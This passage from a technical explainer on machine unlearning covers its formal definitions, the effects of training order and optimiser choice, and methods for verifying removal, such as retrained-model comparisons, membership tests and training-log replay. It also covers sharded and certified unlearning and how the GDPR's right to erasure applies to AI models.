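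Both definitions use a single retrained model for comparison, although a new seed would produce a different one. Exact unlearning compares probability distributions. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, require that

U(T(D), F) has the same distribution as T(D∖F).

Here T is the training algorithm, D is the full dataset and F is the forget set. The unlearning algorithm U receives the trained model and the forget set, and the equality must hold for every forget set in D.

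Suppose gradient descent starts from random weights that average zero. Every run on A and B ends at (1, 1), but runs on A alone end at different points around (1.2, 0.6). An algorithm that unlearns B by always returning (1.2, 0.6) gives the average retrained model, but this is not exact unlearning because its output doesn't vary as retrained models do. To be exact, the algorithm would also have to add a random multiple of (1, −2), the direction in which the weights can move without changing the prediction for A.

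Exact equality is usually too strict for neural networks, so theorists often allow two tolerances, ε and δ. If retraining has probability p of producing a model in a given set, (ε, δ)-unlearning requires that unlearning produce a model in that set with probability at most e^ε × p + δ. The same limit must hold with retraining and unlearning swapped, and both limits must hold for every set of possible models. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, while δ allows a small absolute difference. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, an outcome that has a 10% chance after retraining must have a chance of about 9.0% to 11.2% after unlearning.

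Proofs of this property often need a loss with a single minimum, for which the ambiguity in the table doesn't arise. For example, *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) analyses its method for strongly convex losses.

Exact and (ε, δ)-unlearning both refer to a particular training algorithm, but Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary". They point out that any distribution of useful models would work as the reference if it did not depend on the forget set, even one from a different training algorithm. A developer who trained the two-weight model with gradient descent could then choose sign descent as the reference and leave the weights at (1, 1).

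That match would be a coincidence. If B's target had been 0.6, as in example C, training on both examples would have ended at (1.2, 0.6), while sign descent on A alone would still have ended at (1, 1). Leaving the model unchanged gives the right weights for one value of B's target, but it is not a method of removing B.

Xu and Strohmer (2025) argue in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* that an auditor cannot easily compare a model with a retrained one, because the retrained model is random and unknown. They propose marginal unlearning, which needs only the released model and the original data. It measures how much the model's outputs reveal about whether the inputs came from the retain set alone or from the retain and forget sets together. They prove links in both directions between this criterion and retraining, under conditions on the retrained model's usefulness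 and smoothness. A developer can apply the criterion without specifying an optimiser, but it limits what a model reveals and does not specify which model should result.

### Can the weights show that a model has unlearned?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no definition based on weights alone can work. Their argument has five steps:

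1. Under the definition they criticise, a model has unlearned an example if training without that example could have produced its weights.
2. Training examples affect the weights only through updates, and an SGD update depends on the average gradient of its batch.
3. Different batches can have the same average gradient, or nearly the same, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5.
4. Rounding differences between computers can prevent anyone from repeating an update exactly, so a person who checks a training run must accept a small error at each step.
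5. There can therefore be a dataset without the example that would have produced the same weights at every step, within the accepted error.

If such a dataset exists, the original model already meets the definition of having unlearned the example, even though it was trained on it, and its owner has nothing to change. Thudi and colleagues prove that if both datasets come from the same distribution, the chance of a match under SGD approaches 1 as batches grow, for any tolerance above zero. The proof concerns whether matching data exists and does not show that anyone can find it.

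In the two-weight model, gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (1.2, 0.6) whether it trains on A alone or on A and C, so no one can tell from these weights whether C was in the training data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm that produced the weights.

A definition of unlearning that compares distributions of weights is harder to defeat, because the same weights may be likely after training on one dataset and very unlikely after training on another. Thudi and colleagues argue that an owner could in principle make the distributions match too, by changing how often training draws each batch. Such a definition must therefore also specify the rule for drawing batches, which makes it a definition in terms of the training algorithm, as they recommend.

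Thudi and colleagues leave open how much error a checker should accept at each step. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the error in honest recomputation and compared it with the mismatch that existing forging methods leave. They used four networks with up to 5.7 million weights and recomputed every training step ten times.

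On the same hardware and in standard 32-bit arithmetic, honest errors were at most about 10⁻⁶. When the forging methods replaced every example in a batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. In bfloat16, a less precise number format, the ratio was still about 100.

The results were less clear when only one example in a batch changed. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, the mismatch was about one to ten times the honest error. In other settings it could be nearly 100,000 times the honest error. The mismatch was smallest for examples that the model already fitted well, because their small gradients contribute little to the batch average.

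Suliman and colleagues also studied exact matches in fully connected classifiers. They prove that two different single examples never have the same gradient. With larger batches, if the network's size meets a certain condition, infinitely many different batches have exactly the same gradient. But many of these contain impossible values, such as pixels outside the range 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a match with only valid examples may be computationally infeasible.

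A definition of unlearning still has to refer to the procedure, because weights do not identify the data that produced them. But the practical threat is weaker than the original argument suggested, since a checker who knows how large honest errors are can usually detect the mismatch. The threshold for acceptable error is hard to set, though. For one small network in deterministic arithmetic, recomputation gave no error on the original type of GPU but an error of about 10⁻⁶ on another. A checker who required an exact match would reject an honest developer who had used different hardware.

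### Does the order of training matter?

Developers often train language models in stages, for instance on general text, then on instructions, then on refusals of unsafe requests. Yu and colleagues asked whether the order of these stages affects local unlearning, which uses only gradients on the forget set. The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which reverses gradient descent to raise the loss on the forget set.

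Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and takes one gradient descent step on each example, with a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows what happens when one step of gradient ascent on B follows:

| Training order | Weights after training | Weights after one ascent step on B | Weights after training on A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.6, 0.37) | (0.6, 0.307) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| B, then A | (0.58, 0.39) | (0.58, 0.329) | (0.6, 0.3) |

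Gradient ascent on B nearly recovers the retrained model if B was used last in training. If B was used first, it changed the size of the later update on A, which changed w₁. Gradient ascent on B cannot undo that change because B's gradient has no component along w₁.

Further ascent steps also make the two models differ more. Each step multiplies the distance between w₂ and B's target of 1 by 1.1, so the difference between the two models' values of w₂ grows by the same factor. This difference starts at 0.02 and reaches about 2.35 after 50 steps.

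Yu and colleagues prove a general version for over-parameterised linear regression. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage penalises movement away from the weights left by the previous stage. If the weights differ by Δ₀ before unlearning, then after t steps of gradient ascent they differ by

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX.

The rows of X are the k inputs in the forget set, and η is the learning rate. In directions orthogonal to all of these inputs, M is zero and the difference stays constant. In the remaining directions, the difference grows exponentially, and the proof shows that changing the training order produces an initial difference in those directions.

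The models' predictions on a generic test set therefore diverge too. If both models meet retrain equivalence for the same retrained model with tolerance ε, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most 4ε. Once the difference exceeds 4ε, at least one of the models does not meet retrain equivalence at that tolerance.

The exponential growth also moves both models far from any useful solution. After 50 steps in the small example, w₂ is about −71 in one model and −73 in the other, compared with 0.3 after retraining. Developers stop long before that, so the theorem does not show whether training order matters over the few steps they would take.

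### Four stage orders in language models

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights. Four stages taught each model to follow instructions, recall facts about fictitious authors from a dataset called TOFU, solve maths problems and refuse unsafe requests. The researchers placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. Without the refusal stage, the training sequence would therefore have been the same in all four cases.

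They then unlearned the refusal data with gradient ascent and two variants. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less hard as the unwanted answer becomes less likely than it was before unlearning, and SimNPO does something similar without comparing the model with its earlier self. The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of refusals after one pass through the data. The scores for Llama 1B were:

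| Position of the refusal stage | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.893 | 1.934 | 1.050 |
| Second | 5.341 | 0.660 | 1.471 |
| Third | 6.346 | 1.215 | 1.465 |
| Last | 0.178 | 0.046 | 0.293 |

A fall of 5.341 in natural log-probability divides the probability by about 209, while a fall of 0.178 reduces it by only 16%. The same unlearning procedure on the same data therefore nearly eliminated refusals in one model and barely affected them in another.

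Yu and colleagues call the slow unlearning of recently learned data a recency effect. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusal stage came last. Yu and colleagues report one exception, but their table of scores contains two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models.

Order also affected other abilities. For Llama 13B and Qwen 14B, the change in accuracy on school maths problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. In the smaller Llama models, two versions with almost the same predictions before unlearning diverged once it began, so testing the original model's outputs would not have predicted the divergence.

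The researchers describe only one fine-tuned model per order, so some of the variation among the first three positions may come from training noise. The low scores for the last position are more convincing because they recur across models and methods. The experiment did not measure how close any unlearned model came to a retrained one. It supports the narrower claim that models with different histories diverge, so they cannot all match the same target.

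In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues tested how broadly a model forgets. They taught Llama 3.2-3B two compliant phrasings and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in six different orders, then trained it to unlearn one of the compliant phrasings. In two orders, the other compliant phrasing also became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, the model suppressed only the targeted phrasing. A developer who checked only that phrasing could not have told these outcomes apart.

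The impossibility result applies to local methods that must work without knowing the order in which the model was trained. It does not cover methods that use retain data, methods that change the original training to make later unlearning possible, or certified methods that make stronger assumptions about access.

### Using attribution to predict the target

Even when a developer knows the training procedure, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The developer should raise the loss on each forgotten example only to the level it would have after retraining, but that level is unknown and varies between examples. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. In the two-weight model, the target loss on B is 0.08, 0 or 2, depending on the training procedure.

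Datamodel Matching uses an attribution method to predict the outputs of a model retrained without the forget set. The developer then fine-tunes the existing model to match those predictions on a sample that includes the forgotten examples. In tests on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, this brought the distribution of outputs closer to that of retrained models than existing unlearning methods did, using a small fraction of the compute needed for retraining.

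Datamodel Matching can be no more accurate than the attribution method it uses. An influence function would leave the model at (1, 1) because it assigns B no influence. A datamodel can capture B's effect, but the developer must first train many models.

### Choosing the simplest model that fits

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) defines the target of unlearning without referring to any particular training run. The definition requires more than the lowest loss on the retain set, because an over-parameterised model that fits all its training data already achieves this, and its weights can still carry information about the forget set.

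Their definition adds a measure of complexity, R. The unlearned model should have the smallest R among all models that reach the lowest loss on the retain set. If only one such model exists, it depends on the retain set and R but not on the forget set. In the two-weight model, different choices of R give different answers:

| Complexity measure R | Simplest model that fits A | Prediction for (1, 0) |
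|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the weights | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| Largest absolute weight | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Distance from (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 |

The first two rows match the implicit biases of gradient descent and sign descent when started from zero. A developer who specifies an optimiser and starting weights indirectly chooses a rule like this. The definition makes that choice explicit, so someone who disagrees with the target can object to R itself.

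Block and colleagues also prove that many existing methods cannot reach this target when a model fits all its data perfectly. These methods adjust the trained weights once using gradients of the loss on the forget and retain sets, sometimes rescaling the gradients or adding random noise. With a perfect fit, all these gradients are zero, so the weights change only if noise is added. At (1, 1), for instance, gradient ascent on B doesn't change the weights.

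Their own method uses gradients of the model's predictions, which need not be zero. It chooses the weight change that most reduces complexity while staying perpendicular to the prediction gradients on the retain set, which keeps those predictions approximately the same. The prediction for A has gradient (2, 1), so the weights can move from (1, 1) only along the direction (1, −2). The shortest weight vector on that line is (1.2, 0.6), which is the correct target when R is Euclidean length.

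Block and colleagues prove that this calculation is exact for linear models. In a non-linear network, moving the parameters in a straight line can worsen the fit, so the practical version alternates between simplifying the model and reducing its loss on retained examples. Because this version needs some retain data, the theorem by Yu and colleagues does not cover it.

The simplest model may differ from the one the developer's own retraining would produce. The definition is also less suited to large language models than to models that reproduce their retain data perfectly, because developers usually stop training large language models before they reach that point.

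### The optimiser used for unlearning

Developers also need an optimiser for the unlearning itself. It can differ from the one used in training, and the choice affects how quickly unlearning works. In *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), one pass of unlearning with AdamW produced more forgetting and better performance on retained data than five passes with plain SGD.

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each unlearning loss the same and changed only the optimiser. They removed 5% or 10% of the TOFU data from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights. AdamW and Sophia rescale each weight separately, while Muon and SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, use the matrix structure of the weights. The overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for memorisation, privacy and usefulness, and higher is better. The gradient difference loss in the table combines gradient ascent on the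 forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Loss and optimiser | 1B, 10% removed | 1B, 5% removed | 3B, 10% removed | 3B, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, AdamW | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Gradient difference, Sophia | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Gradient difference, Muon | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gradient difference, SOAP | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
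| NPO, AdamW | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NPO, Sophia | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| NPO, Muon | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| NPO, SOAP | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Retrained model | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

SOAP scored best or tied for best in every column for both losses, but its lead varied. With NPO and 10% of the data removed, the optimiser hardly mattered. With 5% removed, Sophia almost matched Muon, so most of the improvement over AdamW did not require matrix structure. Under a third loss, which redirects a model's internal values on the forget set, Muon scored slightly below AdamW in both tests on the smaller model.

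An unlearned model whose overall score is close to the retrained model's may still not be equivalent to it. In one test of this third loss on the larger model, unlearning with AdamW scored 0.72 overall and retraining scored 0.74. But the unlearned model scored 0.84 on memorisation and 0.69 on privacy, while the retrained model scored 0.64 and 1.00. A higher memorisation score means less memory of the text, so the unlearned model showed less memory of it than a model that had never seen it, which suggests that unlearning had gone too far.

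The optimiser can also affect how long forgetting lasts. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) unlearned Harry Potter books and BBC news articles from models with about 7 billion weights. They then disturbed the models in two ways: quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits (here four), and relearning, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on part of the forget set (here for 100 steps).

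Models unlearned using NPO with Sophia, Adam or 1-bit Adam, which keeps only the sign of each weight's update, had forgotten similar amounts before quantisation. After quantisation, the forgotten text returned more strongly in the models that had used Sophia or full-precision Adam. The sign-based optimisers only occasionally resisted relearning better than Adam.

The most durable forgetting came from a zeroth-order optimiser, which estimates the slope of the loss without calculating a gradient. It shifts the weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. On average, its steps follow the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average loss over nearby weights. The optimiser should therefore favour solutions that withstand small changes to the weights. However, it forgot less before the disturbances and preserved the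 least of the model's useful knowledge.

Lang and colleagues tested whether the optimisers had reached different solutions by measuring forgetting and retained knowledge along straight lines between the final weights. Both stayed stable between Adam and the sign-based optimisers, but not between Adam and the zeroth-order optimiser. Alternating between Adam and the zeroth-order optimiser, and finishing with the zeroth-order one, gave strong forgetting that lasted better than with Adam alone.

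Simpler optimisers may not always make forgetting more durable. Choi and colleagues report that their matrix-based optimisers also reduce recovery under relearning. The size of the updates may also matter. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a higher learning rate made unlearning more robust to quantisation. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and quantisation rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears.

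How durable unlearning needs to be depends on the developer's purpose. A model retrained without the Harry Potter books would still learn them if someone fine-tuned it on the text, so an unlearned model can be equivalent to a retrained one without resisting relearning. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability may need that resistance, even if the resulting model behaves differently from a retrained one.

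## Can anyone verify that data has been unlearned?

Suppose a developer trains the two-weight model on A and B by sign descent from (0, 0), receives a request to forget B, and retrains on A alone. The weights are (1, 1) before and after retraining. A checker who replays a record of the retraining can prove that the developer followed the right procedure and that B's influence is gone, because the new run never used B. Comparing predictions also reveals no trace of B, but it would have revealed none even if the developer had ignored the request.

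Failing to detect the data's influence is therefore weaker evidence than proving its absence. Proof that a developer followed an unlearning procedure establishes that the influence is gone only if the procedure reliably removes it. If a developer took one step of gradient ascent instead of retraining, a perfect record would show that the step took place, but not what remained in the weights. The evidence a checker can get depends on their access, which may be limited to the model's outputs or extend to its internal activations, its weights and training log, or the whole training process.

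### Comparing outputs with retrained models

With access to outputs alone, the most direct check compares unlearned models with many models retrained without the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues measure the difference with a score called the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. The margin here is a measure of how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. For each example, the calculation has four steps:

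1. Train 100 models from scratch on the retain set.
2. Train another 100 models on all the data, then run the unlearning method on each.
3. Record every model's margin on the example and sort each group's margins into a histogram with 20 bins.
4. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two histograms.

If a bin contains a share p of the retrained models and a share q of the unlearned ones, it adds p × ln(p/q) to the divergence. Identical histograms have a divergence of 0. If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models split 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The researchers give empty bins a share of 10⁻⁵, which caps the divergence at about 12.

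They calculate the score for examples from the forget set, the retain set and a held-out validation set. For each set they report the 95th percentile as well as the average, because a good average can hide a few badly unlearned examples. By this measure, earlier gradient-based methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

KLoM evaluates an unlearning method, not a single released model. A checker with one released model has only one margin per example, and can only see where that margin falls among the retrained models' margins. Even a properly retrained model will fall outside the central 95% of those margins on about one example in 20, so one unusual margin is weak evidence that unlearning failed. Developers use unlearning to avoid retraining even one model, but both versions of the test require the checker to train many.

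### How an honest model can fail

The reference models must come from the right training procedure. In the two-weight model, suppose the starting weights a and b are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Retraining on A alone gives these predictions for (1, 0):

| Optimiser | Final prediction | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.2 + (a − 2b)/5 | 1.2 | 0.045 |
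| Sign descent | 1 + (a − b)/3 | 1.0 | 0.047 |

The formula for sign descent assumes very small steps. Both weights then move by the same amount until 2w₁ + w₂ = 3.

A developer who uses sign descent deletes B, retrains honestly and gets a prediction close to 1, but the checker trains the reference models with gradient descent. The honest model's prediction is about 4.5 standard deviations below their average, so the checker wrongly concludes that B's influence remains. This conclusion looks plausible because a model trained on both A and B predicts exactly 1. Over many honest retraining runs, the KL divergence between the two normal distributions would be about 9.0, although no model in either group was trained on B.

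The wrong reference models can also hide a failure. If a developer trains on A and B with gradient descent and then ignores the request, the model still predicts 1. Reference models trained with sign descent also predict 1 on average, so the model passes.

The reference models must therefore match the developer's procedure in everything that affects the outcome, including the architecture and parameterisation, the optimiser and its settings, the order of the training stages and the stopping rule. Their starting weights must come from the same random distribution or pretrained checkpoint as the developer's. Only what would vary if the developer retrained, such as the seed, should vary between reference models. Matching the developer's test accuracy is not enough, because equally accurate models can differ on the output in question.

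Georgiev and colleagues allow a looser choice of reference models. With that choice, a mismatch could mean either that the data still influences the model or that the reference models came from a different procedure. A checker can tell which only by matching the procedure.

### Membership tests

A membership test uses a model's output to infer whether the model was trained on a particular example. Georgiev and colleagues consider U-LiRA, developed by Hayes and colleagues, the strongest existing test of this kind for unlearning. For each example, the checker needs one group of models that were trained on it and then unlearned it, and another group that were never trained on it. The checker fits a normal distribution to each group's outputs, then finds which distribution better explains the output of the model being tested.

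Suppose the unlearned models' outputs have a mean of 2, the other models' outputs have a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An output of 2.5 is then about 2.7 times as likely under the first distribution, so with even prior odds the probability that the model once trained on the example is 73%. Over many outputs, the checker would guess correctly about 69% of the time. An accuracy of 50% would mean the checker could not use the test to tell the groups apart.

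Fitting separate distributions for each example makes the test stricter, because some examples are easy even for models that have never seen them. It also takes a lot of compute. Georgiev and colleagues trained 50 base models and unlearned 40 random forget sets from each, giving 2,000 unlearned models.

A model ruined by unlearning can pass this test. If the model gives the same output for every example, the checker always makes the same guess and is right 50% of the time. In one experiment, gradient ascent came close to this supposedly perfect score while the model's validation accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. KLoM would detect the damage, because the ruined models' margins would differ from those of retrained models.

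A more basic weakness of output-based checks is that a provider can pass them without removing the data's influence, as *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows.

### Comparing internal representations

Zhou and colleagues propose checking a model's internal activations instead. Their method, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), runs the same examples through the original model and the supposedly unlearned one, then measures four changes:

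- which internal units are most active;
- the direction of the list of activations, treated as a vector;
- which reference examples have the most similar activations;
- how close the example is to others of its class, relative to what is typical in that model.

Any update can change activations, so RUV subtracts the average change on an equal number of retained examples. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" 1,000 times to estimate how large the differences could be by chance. The provider's claim passes if the second-largest of the four differences exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, so at least two of the measures must show an effect.

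To use RUV, the checker needs the forget set, some retained examples, a reference set, and both models running in an environment that exposes their activations. The checker does not need the weights, gradients or training log. RUV assumes that the environment reports the activations accurately, and it does not check whether the provider later deploys the submitted model.

Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on image classifiers using six unlearning methods. They report that RUV accepted, on average, 98.9% of genuine unlearning runs when the request covered a whole class or one person's photographs, and 94.9% when it covered 10% of the individual images. It also rejected more than 99% of the submissions designed to fool output-based checks. No independent group has replicated these results.

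In these tests, a run is genuine if the provider carried out an unlearning method, even an approximate one. For individual CIFAR-10 images, RUV accepted 96.1% of retrained models and 95.4% of models unlearned with SCRUB, a gradient-based method. Yet Georgiev and colleagues found that SCRUB often raised the loss on forgotten images too much or too little. Passing RUV is therefore evidence that the provider changed the model in a way specific to the requested data, but not that the result matches a retrained model.

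RUV can also miss incomplete removal. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers retrained models without only part of the requested data:

| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, individual images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

A provider who left a quarter of the requested images in the training data would usually pass.

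The retrained models in these tests started from the original model's initial weights. A new seed could change the activations for every example, including the retained ones, making the removal harder to detect. Any test that requires a change would also reject genuine retraining that leaves the weights unchanged, as sign descent does in the two-weight model.

### Replaying a training log

A training log lets a checker test the procedure as well as the result. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol for proving which data produced a model. The developer gives the checker the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded updates and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

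Suppose the log records a segment of training that starts at weights W₀ and ends at W₁, while the replay ends at W₁′. The reproduction error is

‖W₁′ − W₁‖ / [½(‖W₁′ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)].

The error is the gap between the two end points divided by the average distance the weights moved. In the two-weight model, two gradient descent steps on A move the weights from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.45). If the log wrongly lists sign descent with steps of 0.1, the replay ends at (0.2, 0.2) and the error is about 1.15. With Adam, the log must also contain the running averages at each checkpoint.

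Parallel hardware introduces rounding differences, so the checker can't require an error of zero. But a loose tolerance leaves more room for a false log, including one built on the forging argument. The rounding differences also mean that the checker has to replay short segments from recorded checkpoints instead of the whole run from the start.

### What can a training log prove?

Replaying every segment would take as much computation as training, so Choi and colleagues replay only suspicious ones. They find these by measuring memorisation, which is the average loss on held-out data minus the loss on a training example. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, memorisation of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then slowly fell. If a developer invents a checkpoint, or leaves out much of the data it claims to have used, this peak is missing or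 weaker. Testing 1% of the examples in each segment adds about 1.3% to the original training computation, not counting replays.

As a further safeguard, the protocol requires the developer to calculate the seed from a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset and a number the developer chooses. Changing a single bit of one document gives an unrelated seed, and therefore different starting weights and a different data order. This makes it very hard to find a second dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training. The developer can still try several seeds by changing the chosen number.

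Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an initial proposal and do not prove that they catch every false log. The tests are best at detecting data that the log lists but training skipped, and could distinguish an honest segment from one that skipped 5% of its examples. But someone checking a claim of unlearning needs to know whether the developer trained on data that the log leaves out.

Extra data can make the weights move unusually far between checkpoints. Adding 50% more text from the same source to one segment, or 5% more from a different source (GitHub), produced a visible jump. A modest addition to a few segments could escape detection, and Choi and colleagues say the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations. A forget set containing one book or one person's posts would often be a similarly small addition.

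In an unlearning audit, the checker knows which examples to look for and could measure memorisation of the forget set at every checkpoint. A sudden peak would be evidence that the developer had used the set, but finding no peak would not prove that the set had no influence.

If the log is complete and true, it proves that a particular procedure and dataset produced the weights. For a model retrained from scratch, it also proves that the forget set had no influence, provided the starting weights did not come from a model trained on the forget set and the retain set contains no copies of that data. A log of approximate unlearning does not prove this, because the starting model was trained on the forget set.

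The protocol also requires the developer to show the checker confidential data, code and weights. Its protection against alternative datasets does not cover reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance.

### Training on separate shards

A developer can instead organise training so that data is easier to remove later and the removal is easier to check. Sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021 as SISA, divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the checkpoint saved before the slice that contained the deleted example.

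With five equal shards, removing one example means retraining on at most a fifth of the data. Sharding helps less when several deletion requests arrive together. Ten randomly chosen examples would fall in about 4.5 of the five shards on average, so the developer would have to retrain most of the models.

Retraining only the model whose shard contained the deleted example gives exact unlearning with any optimiser, because the example never affected the other models. Exact here means equivalent to sharded training on the remaining data, not to training one model on all of it. The guarantee fails if all the models started from a pretrained model that was trained on the example. If the optimiser is Adam, its running averages, like the weights, must be restored from before the slice containing the example.

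Sharding can make the combined model less accurate. In the two-weight model, suppose one shard contains A and the other contains B. Gradient descent from (0, 0) gives (1.2, 0.6) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. For A's input, whose target is 3, they predict 3 and 1, so the combined model predicts the average, 2. Using only one example per shard exaggerates the problem, but Georgiev and colleagues also note that exact methods often reduce accuracy.

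A checker needs proof that the developer kept the shards separate from the start, as well as a log of the retraining.

### Certified unlearning by noisy fine-tuning

Certified unlearning modifies an existing model in a way that provably limits how much influence can remain. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, present two such methods. The main one has four steps:

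1. If the list of weights is longer than a limit C₀, shrink it to that length.
2. Calculate the gradient on a batch from the retain set and, if it is longer than a limit C₁, shrink it too.
3. Take an SGD step with weight decay, then add random noise to every weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps T times, then fine-tune normally on the retain set.

After the first step shrinks the models, any two possible models are at most 2C₀ apart, so nobody needs to know which one retraining would have produced. The method adds enough noise to hide a difference of that size, and its limit on gradients restricts how much the two models' later updates can differ.

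The guarantee therefore holds whether the original training used SGD, Adam or another optimiser. Unlike many earlier methods, it doesn't require a convex or smooth loss. But the noisy steps must use SGD without momentum, because a running average would carry information forward from earlier steps. Later unlearning requests must also not depend on the results of earlier ones.

The result is (ε, δ)-unlearning, defined relative to a reference model that is trained without the forget set and then put through the same noisy steps. Koloskova and colleagues use ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which permits noticeable differences between the two models. An outcome with a 10% chance for the reference model can have a chance anywhere from about 3.7% to 27% for the unlearned one. If both procedures are equally likely, someone guessing which one produced a model could be right up to about 73% of the time.

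Even this guarantee requires a lot of noise. The simplest approach is to add it all at once, with variance

σ² = 8C₀² ln(1.25/δ)/ε².

With these values of ε and δ, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of about 9.7C₀, although the whole list of weights is no longer than C₀. If the developer spreads the noise over T steps without weight decay, a sufficient variance at each step is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁γT)²/(ε²T),

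where γ is the learning rate. For C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01, the noise per step is smallest at T = 200. Its standard deviation is then about 29, compared with 194 for a single addition. The noise accumulates over the steps, but training between additions can repair some of the damage. The experiments used a more precise calculation of how much noise was necessary.

Koloskova and colleagues first removed a random 10% of the data from small image classifiers. For a CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 weights, the number of passes through the data needed to reach each accuracy was:

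| Test accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, far below that of Jordan's classifier. In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new layers on top of a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images. Noisy fine-tuning reached 85% on CIFAR-10 in nine passes, 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. The certificate covers the whole model only because the forget set was not used in pretraining.

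Some of the speed-up may come from better starting weights rather than knowledge kept from the original model. In one CIFAR-10 run by Koloskova and colleagues, weight decay halved the weights at each of 30 noisy steps, leaving about a billionth of their original values. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then recovered faster than in retraining. The researchers attribute this to useful information that survived the noise, but the noisy steps may also have produced a better starting point than the usual random initialisation.

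The method is harder to apply to larger models because it adds noise to every weight, so the total disturbance grows with model size. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and their experiments don't include language models.

A checker also needs evidence that the developer added the noise. A log containing the noise would allow a replay, but anyone who can read the full log could subtract the noise from the weights, so the certificate would no longer protect the forgotten data from them.

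### What does the law require?

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances. It applies, for example, when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, has processed it unlawfully, or has no other legal basis for processing it after the person withdraws consent. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. Article 17 does not mention AI models or retraining, and it sets no statistical test for erasure.

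How it applies to a model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model can count as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used.

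Asking whether a model reveals a person's details differs from asking whether it matches a model retrained without their records. The records could still have a slight statistical influence on a model that reveals nothing about the person, and a model retrained without them could reveal the same details if it learned them from another document.

The Board expects authorities to examine a developer's documentation and the model's resistance to attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it reproduce training data. A failed attack shows only that one method did not detect the data, so the strength and variety of the attacks matter. Documentation can show which procedure the developer followed, but authorities still have to judge whether that procedure was adequate.

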